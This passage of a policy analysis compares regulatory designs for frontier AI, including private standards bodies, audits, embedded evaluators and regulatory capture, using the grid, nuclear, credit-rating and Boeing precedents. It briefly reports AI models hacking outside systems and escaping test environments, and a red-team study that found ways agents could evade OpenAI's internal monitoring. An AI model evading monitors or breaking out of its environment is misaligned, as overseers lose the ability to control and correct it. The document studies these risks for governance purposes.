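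FERC's weaker power has worked at least once. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The following March, FERC gave the grid body 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. The body met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November 2014. That was quick for electricity regulation, but the approval still came 19 months after the attack.

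Thomas would combine the two powers. The supervisor could request a rule on a specified topic by a deadline set in statute, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. To keep an administration from using this to take over the body, the supervisor would need to stay within listed subjects, invite public comment, give reasons and face review in court. The companies would then have good reason to write a workable rule, because otherwise officials who know less about the models would write one.

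This works only if the supervisor is able to write a rule itself. An agency with as little funding as CAISI may not be able to produce a credible standard for testing self-improving AI, and the companies would know it.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis would apply the tests to every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight models. Thomas tries to explain how this would work for foreign developers, who would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them, partly because their employees can't get American security clearances. If a foreign model is closed, the law could forbid American cloud companies and resellers from offering it until the body had certified the version they sell.

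Because an open-weight model may have no developer who will cooperate, Thomas would put the duty on companies that deploy it in the United States. The supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. A company could use only a registered model, and it would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

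Such a register could keep a failed model out of banks and hospitals. It wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the weights and removing the safeguards, as Thomas more or less concedes. Testers should therefore judge open models with their safeguards removed. Many of the best open models might then fail, and companies that had built products on them would object loudly. Thomas shares Google's hope that countries will eventually accept one another's test results.

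### What happened with electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the grid body that answers to FERC. Power companies founded it in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Canada. For decades its rules were voluntary, but the companies had good reason to follow them because a failure on one network can spread to the next within minutes.

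On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had failed to trim. The company's alarm software had stopped working, so its operators didn't realise what was happening. The failure spread through eight states and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. An American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated NERC's policies, but NERC had no power to punish them. The task force's main recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, which Congress did in 2005. FERC began enforcing the first 83 standards in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

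The companies' planned AI authority closely resembles NERC before 2003. It would have expert rules and members with some interest in one another's safety, but no way to punish a member that neglected safety. It would also have less experience to draw on than NERC, whose rules were based on 35 years of engineering. When Congress finally acted, it could make those tested rules compulsory. An AI authority that spent 2027 writing good test standards would also give lawmakers something to make compulsory, which would be useful as long as nobody treated the authority as a substitute for the law.

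### What happened with nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best example of an industry policing itself. American utilities founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO kept the grades from the public but showed them to the utilities' chief executives as a group, so the head of a badly run plant had to face peers who knew how it had been graded.

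The utilities put up with this because they had a lot to lose from one another's mistakes. Another meltdown anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also required each operator to help pay for a serious accident at any plant, with a liability that now exceeds $100 million per reactor. And the industry's mutual insurer charged higher premiums for plants with poor INPO grades.

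Even so, peer pressure was sometimes not enough, and INPO was much more persuasive when a government regulator could close the plant. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant didn't improve enough. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a damning report, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards.

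Some of INPO's conditions hold for frontier AI. There are few developers, and their chief executives know one another. An accident at one developer could also affect the others to some extent. For example, in the summer of 2026 the government restricted OpenAI's next model within weeks of acting against Anthropic's. A serious AI-assisted attack could bring restrictions on every developer.

But an AI company can also gain from a rival's trouble. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. When Fable 5 went offline, its business customers could switch to OpenAI or Google the same afternoon. Engineers also knew fairly well what a well-run reactor looked like, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure loss of control. Frontier developers have no common insurance pool. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can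 shut down a reactor, but no American agency has a settled legal power to shut down a dangerous model.

Congress could create some of the missing conditions. It could require frontier developers to share liability for a catastrophe, which would give Google a financial reason to care whether OpenAI's agents can escape a test. Insurers could charge more to a developer that fails an inspection. These measures would make a private regulator work better, but they could also be adopted without one.

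### Could an ordinary agency do the same?

The best argument against a private regulator is that a public agency could have the same advantages. Congress could allow an agency to pay high salaries, charge the companies for its costs, adopt rules quickly and put industry experts on its technical committees. The agency would then have the money and knowledge of a body like FINRA without giving the companies seats on its board. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and can't replace public oversight.

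Thomas accepts that Congress could do this in theory, but says it never has. When Congress wants a fast regulator with industry expertise, it creates a private one under government supervision, as it did for brokers and the electric grid. It doesn't let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers can make.

Thomas is right about the salaries but overstates the rest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own pay scale and funds itself with fees from the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and New York will charge frontier developers for the office that oversees them. None of these agencies has every feature on his list. But his plan also needs Congress to pass a statute that compels membership, sets up a levy and grants an antitrust exception. A Congress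 willing to pass that could presumably fund CAISI with a levy.

A private body may draft a rule faster than an agency, but the supervisor still has to review it, which offsets some of the time saved. Even the SEC, which has supervised brokers' self-regulation since the 1930s, had FINRA's underwriting proposal before it for at least three months.

One possible model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which combines industry funding with government supervision. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. It is legally a private non-profit corporation and can pay well above government rates. Fees from public companies and brokers fund most of its work. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules, and no member may work for an audit firm while serving. Google lists the board among its precedents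 for the FARO, but its proposal includes industry seats, which the accounting board doesn't have.

For AI, that model would keep most of what Thomas wants, including the pay and the levy, and developers would take part through technical committees and published comments. But the government would choose the board, which would remove his main protection against political control. Whether this model is better than his depends on whether one worries more about the companies or the administration, and in 2026 there were reasons to worry about both.

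## Private auditors and evaluators inside the companies

No board inspects the auditors of frontier AI the way the accounting board inspects the auditors of public companies, and until recently there were few AI auditors. In the autumn of 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI let staff from research groups work inside their offices and systems. The public benefit depends largely on what these outsiders check, because "audit" can mean several different jobs.

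### Three kinds of outside check

In a procedural audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, mostly by reviewing paperwork such as test logs and sign-offs. In a substantive audit, the auditor checks whether the model meets an external standard, usually by testing it. In an independent risk assessment, the evaluator studies the model, its safeguards and how the company uses it, then judges how likely a catastrophe is, including by routes that nobody has written a test for. There is no fixed pass mark.

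Heron, the invented model with the leaky filter, would pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose Northmere's framework promised a biological test before release, a safeguard if the model failed, and a repeat of the test. Heron failed in March, Northmere added the filter, and Heron passed in May. An auditor checking the records would find that Northmere had followed its framework. But suppose a regulator also required filters to withstand skilled attackers for 100 hours, and a tester got past Heron's in an afternoon. Northmere would then fail the substantive audit despite having kept its promises.

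Northmere might then build a filter that meets the standard, but a risk assessor could still object. The company's staff have been using Heron since February to write code and run experiments, and a filter on biology questions would not stop Heron from breaking out of a test environment. If no standard covers escapes, only the risk assessor has a reason to raise the subject.

Procedural audits are the cheapest of the three. An ordinary audit firm can do most of the work, and two competent auditors will usually reach the same answer, so the result is a fair basis for a penalty. Risk assessments need scarce experts, who may disagree. Substantive audits need an agreed standard, which researchers don't yet have for loss of control. It therefore makes sense to start with procedural audits, as Google proposes, and it is worth catching companies that skip their own tests. But customers and legislators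 may assume that a company that passes its audit is safe.

### What the companies promised the White House

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The text fills one page, with the signatures on a second. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms, under which each company is to have four layers of "controls and audits":

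1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
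4. An independent committee of the company's own board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer looks most like a procedural audit, because the company decides what "operating as intended" means. A demanding auditor could go further and test a control meant to stop models from hacking by putting a capable model behind it and seeing whether the model gets out. But an auditor who only confirmed that the control existed, and that someone reviewed its alerts, could also claim to have done the job.

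The fourth layer might do more good than it first seems to. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Warnings that go directly to outside directors are harder to dismiss. But those directors may not be fully independent. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board.

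Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord. (The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, which had taken over xAI.) Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies have signed the European code of practice, which has a much stricter rule on outside evaluation, so their decision not to sign the accord doesn't show that they object to outside checks in general.

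Semafor and Politico traced the accord to Zuckerberg, who circulated a draft before the lunch. Two of Politico's sources said Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials also helped shape it. Meta is the developer most opposed to government review before release, and the accord does not require it. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord "a start", though they probably want different next steps.

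The pact is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but both names refer to the same document. Londono (2026) uses the second name in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. So do Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Webindia123, whose list of signatories and layers matches the accord's. Londono considers the pact a positive step in many ways, and a path towards a self-regulation standard, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

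### Deadlines, and what they leave open

The accord is entirely voluntary. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Until then, the most plausible legal threat comes from consumer protection law, because breaking a public promise can count as deception. A company that announced an audit and never commissioned one would be taking a legal risk, but suing over a weak audit would be much harder because the accord doesn't describe a good one.

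The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan set out from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Settle the minimum standards that the controls must meet |
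| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene the board committee for a compliance review |

Awkwardly, a company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor could spend that month preparing, but the contract will probably fix a scope and a price before either side knows how much there is to examine. The last item is only an aim, according to the wording The Jerusalem Post reproduced, so a company whose committee first meets in March will not have broken its commitment.

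The gaps about the auditors are larger. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the page doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and would benefit from rules that favoured established assessors, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the page. A signatory could keep the promise either by hiring experts to attack its models for two months or by paying for a review of its policy documents.

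Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then audits them. American law stops accountants from designing the financial systems of the public companies they audit, because they would be auditing their own work. The accord has no such rule. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. If Northmere had signed, its auditor could find the hole in Heron's filter and tell the board committee, and Northmere could still release the model on schedule without any customer or official learning of the problem.

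Some of this would be easy to fix. Desai wants assessors to state in each report what they examined and what they excluded. A hospital that reads "we did not attack the filter" can judge how far to rely on the audit. She also argues that the job requires both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers get round safeguards, and assurance professionals, who know how to judge a company's controls and the evidence for them.

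The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have a new product that combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests. The SOC 2 examination is a common check on how technology companies protect data, and assessors repeat the technical tests every quarter. Repeating them matters because a model can change, as British testers found when Mythos Preview improved from one checkpoint to the next.

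### Audits that a company could not refuse

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028, so for the first year the state will have the developers' own filings and no outside check on them. The delay does give audit firms time to hire people who understand the models.

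The Illinois duty's great advantage over the accord is that a company can't drop it when a new administration loses interest. Its weakness is that audits are annual, and at the 2026 pace of model releases, auditors will often be examining the records of models that the developer has already replaced. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its ban on new state duties intact, Illinois might never receive its first audit.

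Google's proposed national scheme would begin with confidential procedural audits, and the developer could fix problems before the auditor finalised the report. There is a reasonable case for this, because engineers speak more freely when the auditor's notes stay confidential, and the purpose of an audit is to get problems fixed. Accountants similarly ask clients to correct errors before the accounts are published.

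But a safety lapse can't be fully corrected afterwards, as a figure in the accounts can. Suppose Northmere's framework had required a test before any staff used Heron, and the company had forgotten to run it. Running the test in July would complete the records but wouldn't undo five months of untested use. If the final report left out problems that the company had already fixed, the regulator would see a clean result and couldn't tell a company that lapsed once from one that skips its tests every year and runs them only when the auditor arrives. A better rule would keep the period for repairs but require the auditor to list every lapse, with its start and end dates, and send the list to the supervising agency, even if the public never sees it.

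Anthropic proposes an independent risk assessment instead, and its plan is the most open of the three. Within six months of a law's passage, each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would get the company's latest unredacted risk report and system cards, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then publish a review stating whether the report's information and reasoning were good enough, whether the company's redactions were justified, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk.

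Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a redaction hides instructions for making a pathogen or an embarrassing test score. The evaluator can tell them which it is without revealing the contents. Evaluators would have to keep secrets but would otherwise face few limits on what they publish, and they could complain publicly if the developer obstructed the review.

The proposal is vaguer about access. It doesn't specify how long the evaluator gets, or whether "access" includes a model's internal activity and versions with the safeguards removed, both of which the European code requires. The agency could punish a developer for giving too little time or access, but it would have to decide afterwards how much was enough. Six months is also a short time to find evaluators for every large developer because, as Anthropic admits, there is no mature evaluation industry. The company suggests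 using government or pooled money to build one, and thinks a public agency might eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose whichever evaluator demands the least, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and sometimes assign them at random. Neither the accord nor Google's plan for its first audits would prevent evaluator shopping. For a legislature, the best combination is probably an annual procedural audit and a published risk assessment whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable model, including inside the company. The procedural audit is worth doing every year because it is cheap and hard to dispute.

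### Evaluators with employees' access

Outside evaluators have usually had access to a model over the internet for a few weeks and then written up the results. They could see what the model did in their tests, but little of how the company trained it or what the model was doing inside the company. Publication could also depend on the developer's approval. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive background information. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, as METR disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025).

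Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access close to that of employees. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four groups, and described the arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Besides METR, the groups are Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining what AI systems do; and Goodfire, a company that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

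Those two conditions could matter a good deal. An assessor who notices something worrying outside the agreed scope may have no right to look into it. If an assessor found the hole in Heron's filter in mid-June and agreed to delay publication for six weeks, customers would have been using the model for about a month before they read about it. OpenAI has a fair reason to want some delay, because a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard helps attackers until the company repairs it. Software researchers handle this problem by agreeing to wait a fixed number of days before they publish a flaw, and the same practice would work here.

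One test already gives some evidence of what close access can find. For three weeks, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tried to defeat the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the work began, OpenAI also wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained with rewards for what it does. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

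A procedural auditor would probably have missed this gap, because OpenAI had broken no promise if it had never promised to monitor training runs. A tester who could only use the finished model over the internet couldn't have found it either, since the gap was in the company's internal systems. However, METR described the system as it stood on 21 July and published on 22 October, so the public learned of the gaps three months later.

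Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials whom regulators station at the largest American banks. The comparison holds for access and breaks down over authority:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The company's consent | The company's consent | Law |
| What they can see | Close to what employees see | What the agreed scope covers | Any records or staff they need |
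| Can they publish? | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No, findings are confidential |
| Can they order changes? | No | No | Their agency can |

A bank can't send its examiners home, and if it ignores them, their agency can restrict its business. METR's staff can work inside an AI company only while the company allows it, and the developers most in need of an examiner are the least likely to invite one. METR's only real leverage is that it can publish its findings, which bank examiners can't do. A critical public report may hurt a company that cares about its reputation more than a private letter from a regulator would, but it would do little to a company that had decided the criticism was worth enduring.

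Examiners who work inside a company can also miss what happens there. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in one of the bank's offices lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that the examiners hadn't noticed when the trading office's regular reports stopped reaching them for several months. They learned of the trades from the press. METR's six people at Anthropic would do well to keep a list of what they expect to receive and to treat a missing log as a finding in itself.

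A legislature could combine the strengths of embedded evaluators and bank examiners by legally requiring companies to give evaluators access, as Americans for Responsible Innovation wants for its federal teams, and by letting the evaluators publish what they find. Companies would object that staff will say less to people who can both punish and publish. That is a real drawback, but bank employees talk to examiners all the time, partly because misleading them is a crime.

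### Licensed private regulators

Embedded evaluators can report a problem but can't make a rule. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private organisations that power too. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they describe a system that works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, for example a maximum rate of accidents of a certain kind.
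2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients, checks that they comply and charges them for it.
5. The government monitors the results and takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly.

Unlike FINRA, these regulators would compete. If one built a tool that could inspect a model automatically in a day, developers would switch to that regulator from a rival whose inspection takes a month. Competition would give regulators a commercial reason to invest in better methods, which a government office on a fixed budget doesn't have. Officials would need to know what result they wanted, but not how to achieve it.

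Legislators have borrowed parts of the idea. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to have a licensed verifier. Its verifiers would have less freedom than Hadfield and Clark's regulators, because the bill sets the test they apply and federal officials would write the minimum requirements.

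The main objection is that developers would choose their own regulators, and the easiest way for a private regulator to attract clients is to ask less of them. Banks that issued mortgage securities before 2008 chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon collapsed. Frontier AI could be worse in one respect, because there are so few customers. A private regulator with six clients of equal size could lose a sixth of its income by annoying one of them. A legal shield like SB 813's makes the problem worse, since a certificate from a lax regulator would protect a developer in court just as much as a certificate from a strict one.

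Hadfield and Clark reply that leniency is unprofitable if the government does its part. Private regulators can compete on price and convenience only while holding their clients to the government's minimum standard. A regulator that lets its clients fall below that standard loses its licence and so its whole business, which should deter it more than the loss of a single client.

This works when failures are common enough to count. If the government wants fewer crashes of self-driving cars, it can compare the clients of different regulators within a year or so. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. A regulator with five clients might be so lax that each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. If those chances are independent, the regulator still has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of a spotless record after two years. Officials looking only at its record would have no reason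 to revoke its licence until after a catastrophe.

The government could set outcomes that show up sooner, such as how often a developer's models escape their test environments or how many hours a skilled attacker needs to defeat a filter. The incidents of 2026 suggest that escapes, at least, are frequent enough to compare. But these measures depend on honest reporting from developers or on tests that officials can run themselves. Having officials run the tests removes some of the advantage of private regulators, because a government that can measure how long Heron's filter lasts already has much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

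## Independence from the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator favours the interests of the industry it regulates over those of the public. A private regulator that has to win clients has an obvious reason to go easy on them, but a public agency with a guaranteed budget can be captured too.

### Stigler's theory and the evidence it would need

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and gains most from it. Most later writing on "regulatory capture" starts from his article, though Stigler never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

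Stigler reasoned that companies try to use the government's power because it can force people to do things and they can't. They rarely ask for cash, because new firms would enter the industry and share it, so a rule that keeps new firms out is worth more. By 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler also found that state limits on truck weights in the 1930s tended to be stricter where trucks competed more closely with railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore compete with trains.

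Stigler often inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think scholars have done this far too freely. By their definition (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*), anyone alleging capture has to show that regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended and caused this.

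The intent and cause behind a regulator's decision are hard to establish. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which spared existing stations some competition. Scholars long treated this as a textbook case of regulatory capture. But Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, and that there is no evidence the stations applied improper pressure.

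Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a testing law would prevent $10 billion of harm a year at a cost of $3 billion, and lobbyists obtain exemptions that let $4 billion of the harm through. This is weak capture, because the law is worse than it should be but still leaves the public $3 billion a year better off. If the exemptions let through $8 billion, the capture would be strong, because the public would lose $1 billion a year and be better off without the law. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Only strong capture would justify having no AI regulator, though people often cite the risk of capture in general as a reason not to have one.

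Writing on ProMarket, Carpenter suggests asking whether industry pressure has led an agency to depart from what the legislature intended in its statute. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI to use for this test, so CAISI could come to strongly favour the companies' interests without breaking any promise Congress had made to the public. This is one more reason to write an agency's purpose into law.

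### Five channels of influence

Companies can influence a regulator without bribing anyone. The main channels are these:

- Money: the companies pay the regulator's bills, or support the politicians who set its budget.
- Future jobs: officials avoid offending a company that might hire them. In the other direction, former officials bring their contacts to the company. Cédric O, a former high-level French official, co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted it.
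- Information: the regulator knows mainly what the companies tell it.
- Shared outlook: officials meet the same people, admire them and come to see the industry's aims as the public's. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen.
- The agenda: the companies influence which questions anyone asks. If officials spend a year debating how to score a biological weapons test, they may never get to whether staff should be using the model already.

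For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 about how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, companies' influence over academic research in 10, and their control of information in 9. The sample was small and not random, and most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy.

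Agenda-setting by AI companies can be useful. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and some interviewees worried that such voluntary documents would set the terms for later laws. They largely have, since California and New York now require safety frameworks that work in much the same way. The states got a workable idea from the companies, but they also accepted that each developer would choose its own thresholds.

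### Would a body built by the companies serve them?

Critics of the 2026 proposals argue, roughly, that the new body will depend too much on the companies, which are helping to design it, will pay for it, and employ most of the experts it needs. As a result, they say, it will side with the companies when their interests conflict with the public's. Each of these problems is partly real, and each can be fixed.

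The companies are helping with the design. Zuckerberg circulated the first draft of the White House accord, and three developers are planning their own standards authority. In May 2026, when the administration was reported to be considering a working group made up only of government and industry, Data & Society objected in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* that this left out independent researchers, unions, consumer groups and state regulators. But companies that help write the rules don't win every argument. In Europe, the rule on outside evaluation became stricter between drafts despite industry complaints. Companies' influence also matters less if a legislature sets the body's goals first.

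Industry funding threatens a regulator's independence mainly when the company paying can take the money away. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a lender could switch to it from another regulator by changing its charter. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, did so in 2007, the year before its losses forced it to sell itself. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. New York's charge on frontier developers mostly avoids this problem because it is compulsory and developers can't choose a different supervisor.

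Dependence on the companies' knowledge is harder to break. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in industries where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all three features. An agency can reduce its dependence by running its own tests, demanding original records and paying some of its own staff to argue against the companies' account. It can also hear directly from the companies' employees. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both want whistleblower protection across the industry. These measures don't remove the dependence altogether, but a regulator that has to rely on company information may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation would.

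The conclusion also assumes that nobody resists capture. Moss and Carpenter credit courts, journalists and public comment periods with keeping many American agencies fairly honest, but these only work when outsiders can see what an agency is doing. The administration had still not published its framework for testing models months after officials finished it, and Google wants its first audits to stay confidential. Both choices remove some of the best existing protection against capture.

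### Credit ratings before 2008

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the credit-rating industry is the closest precedent for AI companies paying their own evaluators. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell bonds backed by home loans needed a good rating, because many pension funds and insurers could buy only highly rated debt. The bank chose and paid the rating agency, and could go to a competitor if it expected a better grade there. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that Moody's revenue from rating such structured products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest grade to about 30 mortgage securities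 every working day, and it eventually downgraded 83% of them.

The weakness in credit rating was that clients could choose their agency. An agency that kept its standards high could lose the business, while the investors who relied on the grade had no say in who gave it. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay by Aidan Gomez, also blames the government. In 1975 the SEC recognised three agencies for use in its capital rules without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three.

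More competition among credit rating agencies wouldn't have been enough, though Gomez has a point about closed lists. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two larger agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Licensing more AI evaluators could have the same effect if developers remain free to pick among them.

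Under the White House accord, each signatory apparently chooses and pays its own auditor, the same arrangement that failed before. One difference is that some leading evaluators, including METR, are non-profits with no shareholders to please. But they still depend on the developer for access, and the threat of losing it can influence them much as the threat of losing a fee can.

In May 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, so that banks could no longer choose their own. The final law told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into effect. Anthropic's suggestion that agencies sometimes assign AI evaluators at random is therefore stricter than anything the credit rating agencies have had to accept.

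### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Authorities around the world grounded the MAX, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept it grounded for 20 months.

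The FAA never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorised some Boeing employees to certify parts on its behalf. Of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 to Boeing at first and had delegated 79 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a House committee's investigation.

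Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The early version would have acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but the later one could also act at low speed and move the tail much further. Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they didn't. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline crews would need, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

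The FAA failed because it depended on Boeing for information, and because the people it had appointed to look out for the public also had to answer to Boeing's managers. Unlike the rating agencies, it didn't need fees from the company it oversaw. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress let the delegation continue, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve the employees doing this work individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

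Frontier AI has no certification system to delegate, but some of the 2026 proposals would similarly rely on developers to check their own work. Thomas's licensed safety officers would be paid by the developer whose tests they sign off, and under Google's plan the developer would attest to its own compliance. Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff are more independent in one respect, because the developer's managers can't promote or dismiss them.

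Any system that lets a company's employees certify its models should cancel an approval when the company changes a safeguard that the approval relied on. Suppose a licensed officer at an AI company, Northmere, approves the filter on its model Heron in May. In June, customers trying out the model complain that it refuses harmless biology questions, so the company loosens the filter. If Northmere doesn't have to report the change, the government is left with a signed approval for a filter that is no longer in use.

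Delegation would be riskier for AI than for aircraft, because the FAA could at least judge Boeing's work against decades of accident records.

### Do the leading companies want strict rules?

Companies may try to weaken the rules, but David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, thinks that some want rules strict enough to hold back their competitors. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He later conceded that the company's motives might be ideological, but said that the effect would still be regulatory capture because new firms could not overcome the barriers (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). In August 2026 he called Anthropic's proposed agency a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

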